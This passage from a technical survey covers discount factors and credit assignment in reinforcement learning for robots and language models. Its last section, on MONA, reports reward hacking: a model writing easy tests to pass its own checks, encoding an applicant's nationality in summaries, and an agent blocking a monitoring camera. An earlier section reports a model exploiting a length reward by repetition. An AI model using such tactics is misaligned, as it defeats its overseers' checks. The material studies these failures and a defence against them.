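If the true objective is discounted, leaving out the weight γᵗ biases the policy update. Zhang and colleagues compared the discounted returns of PPO with and without the weight on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. PPO without the weight did better in eight.

Late steps in an episode may help to train the hidden layers even when they barely affect the discounted return. One experiment tested this by adding a second policy output to the network. The output that controls the robot learned with the correct weight γᵗ, while the second output learned from the same data with weight 1 − γᵗ and influenced the robot only through the shared layers. Adding the second output improved correctly weighted PPO in all eight cases, and in five the result roughly matched PPO without the weight.

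They also built tasks in which late rewards were misleading, by reversing the sign of every reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, which takes about 60 steps at γ = 0.95. PPO without the weight did much worse than the correctly weighted version in 10 of the 12 cases, because it also learned from the reversed rewards. The network with the spare output did about as well as the correctly weighted one. Omitting the weight therefore helps when early and late steps call for similar behaviour, as they do for a running robot, but can make performance much worse when they don't.

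### A Taylor expansion between two discount factors

Tang and colleagues looked for objectives between the short-horizon one that is easy to learn and the long-horizon one that the designers want. Call the lower discount factor γ, the higher one γ′ and their difference d. A reward t steps away should have weight γ′ᵗ, and the binomial theorem gives

γ′ᵗ = (γ + d)ᵗ = γᵗ + t · d · γᵗ⁻¹ + …

Stopping after the first term gives the ordinary discounted value. Keeping the second as well gives the first-order expansion, which in terms of values is

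v_γ′(s₀) ≈ v_γ(s₀) + d · E[v_γ(s₁) + γ · v_γ(s₂) + γ² · v_γ(s₃) + …]

In other words, the agent treats the discounted values of later states as if they were rewards, and adds up a discounted sum of those. Repeating the step gives higher orders. With P as the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I as the identity matrix, the full series is

v_γ′ = v_γ + Mv_γ + M²v_γ + …, where M = d(I − γP)⁻¹P

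If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the error after order K is at most

(d/(1 − γ))ᴷ⁺¹ · R_max/(1 − γ′)

For γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.999 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible value is 1,000, and the error can be as large as 900 at order zero, 810 at first order and 314 at tenth order. Guaranteeing an error below 10 requires order 43. The next table shows the same slow progress in the weight that each order gives to a single reward.

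| Steps to the reward | γ = 0.99 | First order | Tenth order | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

High orders add noise because each term is estimated from samples. Tang and colleagues expanded from γ = 0.2 to 0.8 on a random task with ten states, and the error from sampled estimates first fell as the order increased, then rose slightly. The best order is lower when the underlying value estimates are noisier.

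The experiments on simulated robots used the first-order expansion in PPO and measured the agents' total reward over 1,000 steps. This version generally learned faster, reached higher scores or varied less between runs than ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.999 in ordinary PPO generally made it worse. However, the learning rate was tuned only for the baseline, so part of that drop may come from a learning rate unsuited to larger values of γ.

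A longer horizon also seems unlikely to have produced the gains. The agents mixed 99% of the ordinary estimate with 1% of the first-order one. If γ′ was 0.999, this mixture raised the weight of a reward 500 steps away by only 4.5%, from 0.0066 to 0.0069. A change that small could hardly make an agent pursue a reward it had ignored before. The experiment shows that the modified estimate can help PPO, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss from discounting the estimate recovers.

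A second modification left the critic at γ = 0.99 and changed only the weight of each policy update. Tang and colleagues used order 100, at which the weight is practically 0.999ᵗ and falls to about 0.37 by the end of a run. This also generally improved on standard PPO, which weights all steps equally, again without a longer horizon in the critic. They suggest that updates near the time limit deserve less weight because they can influence little of the reward.

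### Raising, varying and combining discount factors

Some well-known systems did not use a single fixed discount factor. In a training run described in 2018, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the team game Dota 2. The agent acted about 7.5 times per second, so the weight of a reward halved with every 46 seconds of delay at the first setting and with about every five minutes at the last. A game took around 45 minutes, or 20,000 actions.

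The agent was also gaining practice as its horizon grew, so the schedule alone doesn't show that a longer horizon helped. A later experiment in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) gives better evidence, because it continued training an already trained agent with different horizons. Longer horizons raised the agent's win rate against the version it had started from, with diminishing returns. Nota's convergence proof for a rising γ gives no reason to start with a low γ, but the experiments with PPO suggest that a critic learns to predict returns over short horizons more easily.

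Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues presented in 2020, learned a family of 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and different rewards for exploring. A separate learning rule chose among them during training. Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. One of the hardest was Skiing, in which the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run. A penalty 1,000 steps away keeps a weight of 0.90 at γ = 0.9999, but only about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99. Agent57 also changed how the agent explored and represented values, so its overall success does not isolate the effect of the discount factor.

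In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues trained one network to predict values at many discount factors. They wanted an agent to use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). That weight is the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1, so averaging many ordinary value functions approximates the hyperbolic one. Their agent outscored Rainbow, a strong variant of the deep Q-network, on most of the 19 Atari games they tried. But an agent that learned values at all the discount factors and used only one of them to choose actions did about as well. The benefit therefore came mainly from training the shared layers on the extra predictions, much as the spare policy output helped the robots of Zhang and colleagues.

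### Testing the horizon explanation on OneMax

A low discount factor is easy to blame when an agent behaves short-sightedly, but few studies test whether it is the cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* tests this with agents that control a genetic algorithm searching for a hidden string of n bits, a standard problem called OneMax. At each iteration the agent sets the population size, and its reward is the number of bits gained minus the number of candidate strings the algorithm evaluated. The bits gained add up to almost the same total in every successful run, so maximising the undiscounted reward means finding the string with as few evaluations as possible, which is also how the policies are scored.

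With a good policy, a run takes about 67 iterations for 50 bits and 150 for 100 bits. Agents trained at γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, did well at 50 bits and worse on longer strings. The researchers proposed that this was because the runs had become longer than the horizon, and retrained the agents at five discount factors. They used PPO and DDQN, a version of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimation. The table shows the evaluations per bit for the best policy found, where lower is better. For comparison, a policy derived from theory needs 5.93 evaluations per bit at 100 bits and 6.30 at 300 bits.

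| γ_train | DDQN, 100 bits | DDQN, 300 bits | DDQN with shifted reward, 300 bits | PPO, 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

The prediction held for DDQN with the plain reward. Raising γ from 0.99 to 1 improved its best policy from much worse than the theoretical policy to better than it. DDQN also improved over training as a whole. At 100 bits, a measure of the agent's distance from the theoretical policy throughout training fell from 4.32 to 0.99.

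Subtracting a constant from every reward reversed the result. This shift makes actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores more. With the shift, γ = 0.99 learned best, and at 100 bits the same measure was 0.34 at γ = 0.99 and 4.26 at γ = 1. Learning at the default setting was therefore stable only with the shifted reward.

The researchers suspected that shifting the rewards by a constant moves all values by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which would grow without bound as γ approaches 1. But the size of the network's updates levelled off at about the same point for every γ from 0.99 to 1, so the explanation remains open. In a task that ends, subtracting a constant from each reward also penalises every extra step, so even γ = 1 no longer matches the score exactly.

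The success of the shifted reward at γ = 0.99 also complicates the original diagnosis, because more exploration let the agent find good policies for 300 bits at a horizon of 100 steps. The short horizon therefore did not make good policies impossible to find, but it seems to have made them hard to find for an agent that explored too little.

Raising γ had almost no effect on PPO at 300 bits. It helped at 50 bits when the researchers divided the rewards by n, reducing the evaluations per bit from 5.53 to 5.02. They attribute PPO's failure to the variance of undiscounted returns, which they found to be far larger than at γ = 0.99. But two remedies aimed at variance didn't help, so the experiments don't establish that variance causes the failure.

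The maintenance study *Planning or Learning* proposes the horizon explanation but does not prove it, and raising γ to 0.999 changed little there. Such a check is hard to interpret, because in the OneMax experiments a similar increase fixed one algorithm's failure but left another algorithm stuck on the same task.

### A different discount factor for every state

A single γ is a compromise if long horizons help in some states and hurt in others. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends PPO and SAC with a small network trained to output a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

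Choosing a training objective for this network is difficult. If it is trained to minimise the critic's prediction error, it can reduce that error by lowering γ everywhere, because γ is part of the target that defines the error and a lower γ makes the target depend less on uncertain future values. In a test on a navigation task, the discount factors collapsed in this way to about 0.911, with a standard deviation of only 0.0014 across states.

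Wang and colleagues instead ask the network to make a one-step estimate agree with a longer one:

r + γ(s) · v(s′) ≈ the next five rewards plus the critic's value after them, discounted at a separate reference rate

If the reward is 1 and the next state's value is 100, the best γ(s) is 0.98 when the five-step estimate is 99 and 0.96 when it is 97. The reference rate is held fixed during the update, so the network can't improve the match by changing the target. With this objective, the discount factors on the navigation task averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

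The next table gives the mean total reward and standard deviation over five training runs. The uncertainty rule is a simpler method that lowers γ where two value networks disagree.

| Algorithm and robot | Fixed γ = 0.99 | Uncertainty rule | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Humanoid | 5,371 ± 11 | 6,606 ± 60 | 6,908 ± 22 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,101 ± 748 | 3,621 ± 188 | 4,130 ± 1,155 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 412 ± 40 | 434 ± 99 | 477 ± 51 |
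| PPO, Ant | 990 ± 114 | 1,019 ± 222 | 1,172 ± 190 |

The gain for SAC on Humanoid is large and consistent. On Ant, the results vary so much between runs that the size of the gain is still uncertain after five runs. PPO's scores on Humanoid are less than a tenth of SAC's with either method.

AdaGamma's learned discount factor could outperform a fixed 0.99 simply because its average is a better value. To test this, Wang and colleagues fixed γ at the learned average and also tried a wider range of fixed values, and they report that AdaGamma still did better. These comparisons directly test whether varying γ between states matters, but they don't establish that the agent looks further ahead. On the navigation task, the average γ of 0.971 gives an effective horizon of about 34 steps, a third of the usual 100. The training signal also includes only five steps of reward before it relies on the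 critic, so it can't reflect a distant reward that the critic has missed.

AdaGamma was also tested on a delivery company's coupon system, with about a million users split between it and ordinary SAC for four weeks. The AdaGamma group placed more additional orders at nearly the same discount cost. This shows that the method can work outside simulators, but the test had no group with a better-tuned fixed γ.

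### Why the best setting changes between benchmarks

In sweeps of γ on simulated robots, actor-critic algorithms usually do better with a horizon well short of the 1,000 steps on which they are scored. Zhang and colleagues found this for PPO's critic, Tang and colleagues saw performance drop at γ = 0.999, and Wan and colleagues saw the same in most of their continuing tasks. But these robots get reward at nearly every step, so the sweeps mostly measure how well an algorithm learns at each γ, not whether it would give up reward now for a larger one much later.

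The best discount factor also depends on the rest of the algorithm. On OneMax, it was 1 for DDQN with the plain reward and 0.99 with the shifted one, while an automatic search over seven PPO settings chose 0.986. The logarithmic mapping of van Seijen and colleagues lowered the best value for the same Atari games. Zhang and colleagues left out generalised advantage estimation, a standard part of PPO with its own setting for limiting noise, so the best critic discount in an ordinary PPO program may differ from theirs.

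A discount factor and reward that work on a small task can fail on a larger version of it. DDQN with γ = 1 and the plain reward beat the theoretical policy on strings of up to 500 bits. At 2,000 bits it needed 7.19 evaluations per bit, compared with 6.82 for the theoretical policy and 6.66 for DDQN with the shifted reward and γ = 0.99. The undiscounted objective still matched the score exactly, but the agent could no longer learn a good enough policy for it.

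The discount factor γ applies per step, so the horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. OpenAI Five's initial γ of 0.998 gave a half-life of 46 seconds at 7.5 actions per second. If the agent acted four times as often, the same γ would give a half-life of under 12 seconds, and keeping the 46-second half-life would require a γ of about 0.9995. Using a discount factor from a benchmark with a different time step therefore changes the horizon in seconds, even if the two tasks are otherwise the same.

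## Evidence from training language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is a step, so a discount factor applies to every token. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can be 10,000 tokens long, ten times as many steps as a simulated robot's run, and often the only reward comes after the last token.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A program or another model then scores the response, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for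 a wrong one.

### Why most training uses γ = 1

If the only reward, R, comes at the end, the return from a token k steps earlier is γᵏR. The table shows this return for R = 1.

| γ | 1,000 tokens earlier | 10,000 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A discount factor γ of 0.99, the usual setting in robotics, would make the final reward negligible for most tokens in a long solution, and even 0.999 would do the same to the early tokens of a 10,000-token solution. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values.

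The usual reasons for discounting are also weaker for language models. Responses have a maximum length, so the sum of rewards is finite without a discount. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected return at γ = 1 is the probability of a correct answer, which is what designers usually report. Discounting also does little to help with noise, because no unrelated rewards follow the one at the end of the response. For responses of equal length, it shrinks a token's effect on the return and the randomness of the return by the same factor.

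### How a discount divides credit among tokens

The effect of a discount also depends on whether the algorithm keeps the outer factor γᵗ from the policy-gradient theorem, which common implementations drop. In a response of T tokens with one final reward, the token at step t sees a return of γᵀ⁻ᵗR. Multiplying by the outer factor gives

γᵗ · γᵀ⁻ᵗ · R = γᵀR

which is the same for every token in the response. A correctly weighted discount therefore makes long responses count for less but treats their early and late tokens alike. Without the outer factor, late tokens get most of the credit. At γ = 0.999, the last 1,000 tokens of a 10,000-token response receive 63% of the total weight.

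### Separate discounts for correctness and repetition

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested discounts below 1 in PPO. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate long solutions written by another model. They then trained it with PPO on competition problems from the MATH dataset, allowing up to 14,336 tokens per response.

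The reward for a correct answer ranged from 2 for a very short response to 1 for a very long one. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 10 for a very short response to almost nothing for a very long one, which encouraged the model to keep working when it was unlikely to be right. Reaching the length limit also brought a penalty of 10. With enough training, the model exploited this scheme by repeating itself on hard problems instead of solving them. Yeo and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.05 on every token in a repeated run of 40 tokens.

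The two kinds of reward arrive at different places. The correctness reward comes at the end and depends on the whole solution, while the repetition penalty falls on the offending tokens themselves. Yeo and colleagues changed PPO so that each kind had its own discount factor. The update for the token at step t used

Σₖ (γ_cᵏ · correctness reward at t + k + γ_pᵏ · repetition penalty at t + k) − v(sₜ)

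where γ_c applies to correctness, including the penalty for reaching the length limit, and γ_p to repetition. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. MATH-500 resembles the training problems. The others are AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, TheoremQA, which covers science and engineering as well as mathematics, and a sample of the general test MMLU-Pro.

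| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

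With a discount factor of 0.999 on the correctness reward, the model ended up below its starting score on three of the four tests, and with 0.99 it did so on all four. If the reward had only become too weak to learn from, the scores should have stayed near their starting values. The decline suggests that the updates themselves made the model worse.

As γ_c fell, the model wrote "alternatively" more often and abandoned approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only a few tokens just before the correct answer received credit, so the earlier steps that made the answer possible were undervalued. At γ_c = 0.99, a useful step 500 tokens before the answer gets less than 1% of the reward. Discounting also shrinks the 10-point penalty for reaching the length limit. Even at 0.999, the penalty falls to about 0.000008 points at 14,000 tokens before the limit,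 so it barely counts against the opening of the response that led to it.

The case for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. With correctness undiscounted, a discount factor of 0.999 on the repetition penalty beat a factor of 1 (no discounting) on three of the four tests. A factor of 0.99 beat 1 only on MATH-500, although Yeo and colleagues used 0.99 in many other experiments. A short horizon makes sense for a penalty applied where the mistake occurs, but these differences are small compared with the damage from discounting correctness.

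### A reward can fade even when γ = 1

PPO has another setting that can shrink a final reward exponentially. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual way to judge actions in PPO, combines the critic's prediction errors. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, the error at each token is the change in the critic's value,

δₜ = v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)

and the last error is the actual reward minus the critic's last value. The estimated advantage of a token is

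δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus v(sₜ). A lower λ reduces noise by relying more on the critic.

Unlike γ, λ does not change the objective. If the critic is exact, the immediate error δₜ already contains the token's expected effect on the final reward, so λ causes no bias. But suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at every token because it hasn't learned to tell good partial solutions from bad ones. Every error is then zero except the last, which is 0.5 for a correct answer. At λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate is 0.003 for a token 100 steps earlier and about 3 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 steps earlier. Most of the solution therefore gets no usable signal, even though γ = 1.

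*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan et al., 2025) attributes PPO's failure on long reasoning to a critic that starts with biased values and to the decay of the reward signal. The proposed remedy, VC-PPO, trains the critic before reinforcement learning begins and uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic can learn from the undecayed final reward, while the policy update uses a lower λ to limit noise.

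*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two other solutions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a training system from 2025, sets both γ and λ to 1. VAPO, also from 2025, raises λ for longer responses. For example, λ = 0.999 for a 1,000-token response and λ = 0.9999 for a 10,000-token response both leave the first token with about 37% of the final error.

Gong and colleagues keep γ at 1 and apply λ once per segment instead of once per token. A new segment starts wherever the model writes a low-probability token, which they assume marks a change of direction in the reasoning. Within a segment, errors pass back without decay. If a 1,000-token response has 20 segments and λ is 0.95, about 36% of the final error reaches the first tokens.

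The paper also proves a bound on the bias, assuming that segments have equal length and that the critic's largest possible error grows exponentially with distance from the end. If that error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 100 tokens and λ is 0.95, lengthening the segments from 1 token to 50 cuts the part of the bound that depends on segment length from 83% to 7% of the critic's largest possible error at the current token. Setting λ = 1 removes this part, so reducing bias is not by itself a reason to use segments. They are useful if they also keep the noise lower than λ = 1 does.

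Gong and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-base on 17,000 mathematics problems. The segmental method averaged 41.0% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 38.8% for PPO with λ = 1 and 38.9% for PPO with a λ that adapts to length. The adaptive version did slightly better than the segmental method on one set. The segmental method also beat the alternatives with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. The two-point gain is modest, and since γ was 1 throughout, it comes from how the algorithm assigns credit and not from a longer horizon.

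### Discounting to make reasoning shorter

A discount on the final reward favours short responses. Designers may want this, because every extra token takes computing time. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a discount for this purpose in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that a mild enough one shortens reasoning without reducing accuracy.

Their analysis assumes that a response has a maximum length and that a deterministic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no other reward. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average length of its successful responses. For γ close to 1, its discounted return is approximately

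p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

At γ = 1, only accuracy, p, matters. Just below 1, accuracy still outweighs length, but between two equally accurate policies, the one with shorter successful responses scores higher. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. If the set of policies is finite, any policy that is optimal at a γ above the Blackwell threshold has these properties.

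The threshold can be very close to 1 when policies have similar accuracy. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time after 500 tokens and another 78% of the time after 300. The more accurate one has the higher discounted return only if

0.80 · γ⁵⁰⁰ > 0.78 · γ³⁰⁰

which requires γ above about 0.99987, an effective horizon of 7,900 tokens. At γ = 0.999, the less accurate policy wins by 0.58 to 0.49. Ayoub and colleagues also prove a limit on how close to 1 the threshold can lie, but the limit depends on the number of states. In text generation, every possible sequence of tokens is a state, so it gives no practical value for γ.

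They therefore search for γ by experiment. They first tune training without a discount, then lower γ as far as they can without reducing accuracy on the training problems. If a response contains K reasoning tokens, its reward is

γᴷ · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + formatting reward

The discount excludes the final answer because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. The training method also penalises rapid changes to the policy, since a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

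The next table compares training with and without a discount. The small models were trained on the same collections as the tests, and the last eight rows show models trained on a separate set of problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
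| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
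| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose on most tests and fell slightly on the Olympiad problems for both models. The theorem does not predict the large gains on AMC 2023, and Phi-4's rise on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of 30 problems. Ayoub and colleagues also kept only discounted settings that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, which favours the claim. In a separate sweep on GSM8K with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

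These results seem to conflict with those of Yeo and colleagues, who found that even γ = 0.999 did harm. One likely reason is that most responses here had fewer than 1,000 tokens, while Yeo and colleagues allowed more than 14,000. How credit is assigned to tokens may also matter. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward of the whole response and used GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit. This matches the correctly weighted update, whereas Yeo and colleagues discounted separately from each token. No experiment here compares the two forms of discounting on the same task.

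GRPO complicates the theory further because it can amplify small differences in discounted reward. It generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of two correct responses of 200 and 300 tokens, their discounted rewards at γ = 0.9999 differ by only about 0.01. After the division they become +1 and −1, the same values as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. The pressure towards brevity can therefore be strong on easy problems even with γ very close to 1.

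Discounting also differs from subtracting a small penalty for each token, though Ayoub and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A wrong answer has a discounted reward of zero at any length, so discounting does not directly favor shorter wrong answers. A per-token penalty does, because it applies to wrong answers too. Designers who mainly want to save computing time on problems the model can't solve would need the penalty.

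### Giving early tokens more weight in preference training

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, add a discount to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses in which a person or a program has marked one as better, without generating and scoring new responses during training. For each token in a response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that token to a fixed reference model's. It adds these values up over the response and adjusts the model to give the better response the higher sum.

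D²PO multiplies the term for the token at position t by γᵗ, so early tokens count most. The same γ had the opposite effect in Yeo and colleagues' experiments, where the reward came at the end of the response and early tokens counted least.

Shao and colleagues chose this weighting because ordinary DPO changed the models' predictions most near the start of a response. Later tokens were already easy to predict from the preceding text, so the researchers expected improving the opening to help more.

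They also give a bound on the loss when the true discount factor is 1. Let H be the maximum length and R the largest reward per token in absolute value. Let h = 1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹, the total weight of all positions, and let d measure how far the policy's choices are from the optimal ones, from 0 for identical choices to 1 for no overlap. The loss is then at most

2R(H − h) + 2R · h² · d

As in Jiang and colleagues' bound, raising γ reduces the first term and increases the second. Shao and colleagues conclude that the best γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. For a fixed d, however, the bound is smallest at h = 1/(2d), so the best γ is below 1 only if d exceeds 1/(2H). With H = 2,048, this threshold is about 0.0002, which most trained models probably exceed.

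If d is 0.01, the bound is smallest at h = 50, or γ ≈ 0.98. This agrees well with the experiments, but the bound guarantees almost nothing. Its minimum is 2R(H − 1/(4d)), or 4,046R here, while no policy can lose more than 4,096R. The calculation also holds d fixed, although changing γ changes the policy and therefore d.

The experiments are better evidence. Shao and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare their answers with those of other models. Nearly every γ below 1 did better than ordinary DPO, 0.98 did best, and values above 1 did worse on two of the tests. The table shows win rates when the training pairs came from the model's own responses. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

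| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, D²PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 53.3% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Four human evaluators also preferred the D²PO version of Gemma on both tests. At γ = 0.98, a token at position 200 has a weight of 0.018, so these models learned almost entirely from the openings of responses. Discounting the later tokens worked better than cutting them off. When Shao and colleagues trained Gemma on only the start of each response at full weight, it scored 57.4% on Arena-Hard, barely above ordinary DPO.

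The exponential form does not seem essential. Training with a weight that fell as a power of the position scored 71.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 66.4% for D²PO, though with longer answers and a slightly lower score on AlpacaEval 2. The experiments support giving early tokens more weight, but they don't confirm that the bound explains why this helps.

### A short horizon as protection against a bad reward

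A longer horizon helps only if the specified reward measures what the designers want. If the reward has a loophole that takes several steps to exploit, an agent with a long horizon is more likely to find it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method for this case, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

In the value of an action, MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

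immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The optimisation uses γ = 0 between steps, where a step can be a whole response and not just a token. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve an action whose benefits come much later. It does not learn to prepare an exploit merely because the exploit eventually led to reward.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The specified reward depended on whether the program passed the model's own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so the specified reward rose while the programs became less correct. Under MONA, another language model judged the quality of the tests, and success in the second step did not affect the update for the first. The model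 earned less of the specified reward but wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its summary. The specified reward favoured decisions that depended partly on the applicant's nationality, which the summary was supposed to leave out. Ordinary training led the model to convey the nationality indirectly in the summary, but MONA largely avoided this.

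The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box pushed in, and a camera ended the episode when it detected one going in, but the specified reward counted every box. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with a box and push in more. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended, and so earned less of the specified reward. Its policy is myopic for that reward, in the terminology of the earlier sections, but better by the true objective.

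MONA's protection depends on the overseer. If the overseer doesn't recognize the value of an unusual but useful first step, the agent has no other way to learn it, and performance suffers. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step. If the overseer bases approval on which actions led to high reward in the past, approval passes the later reward back to the earlier action, and training again rewards the multi-step exploit.
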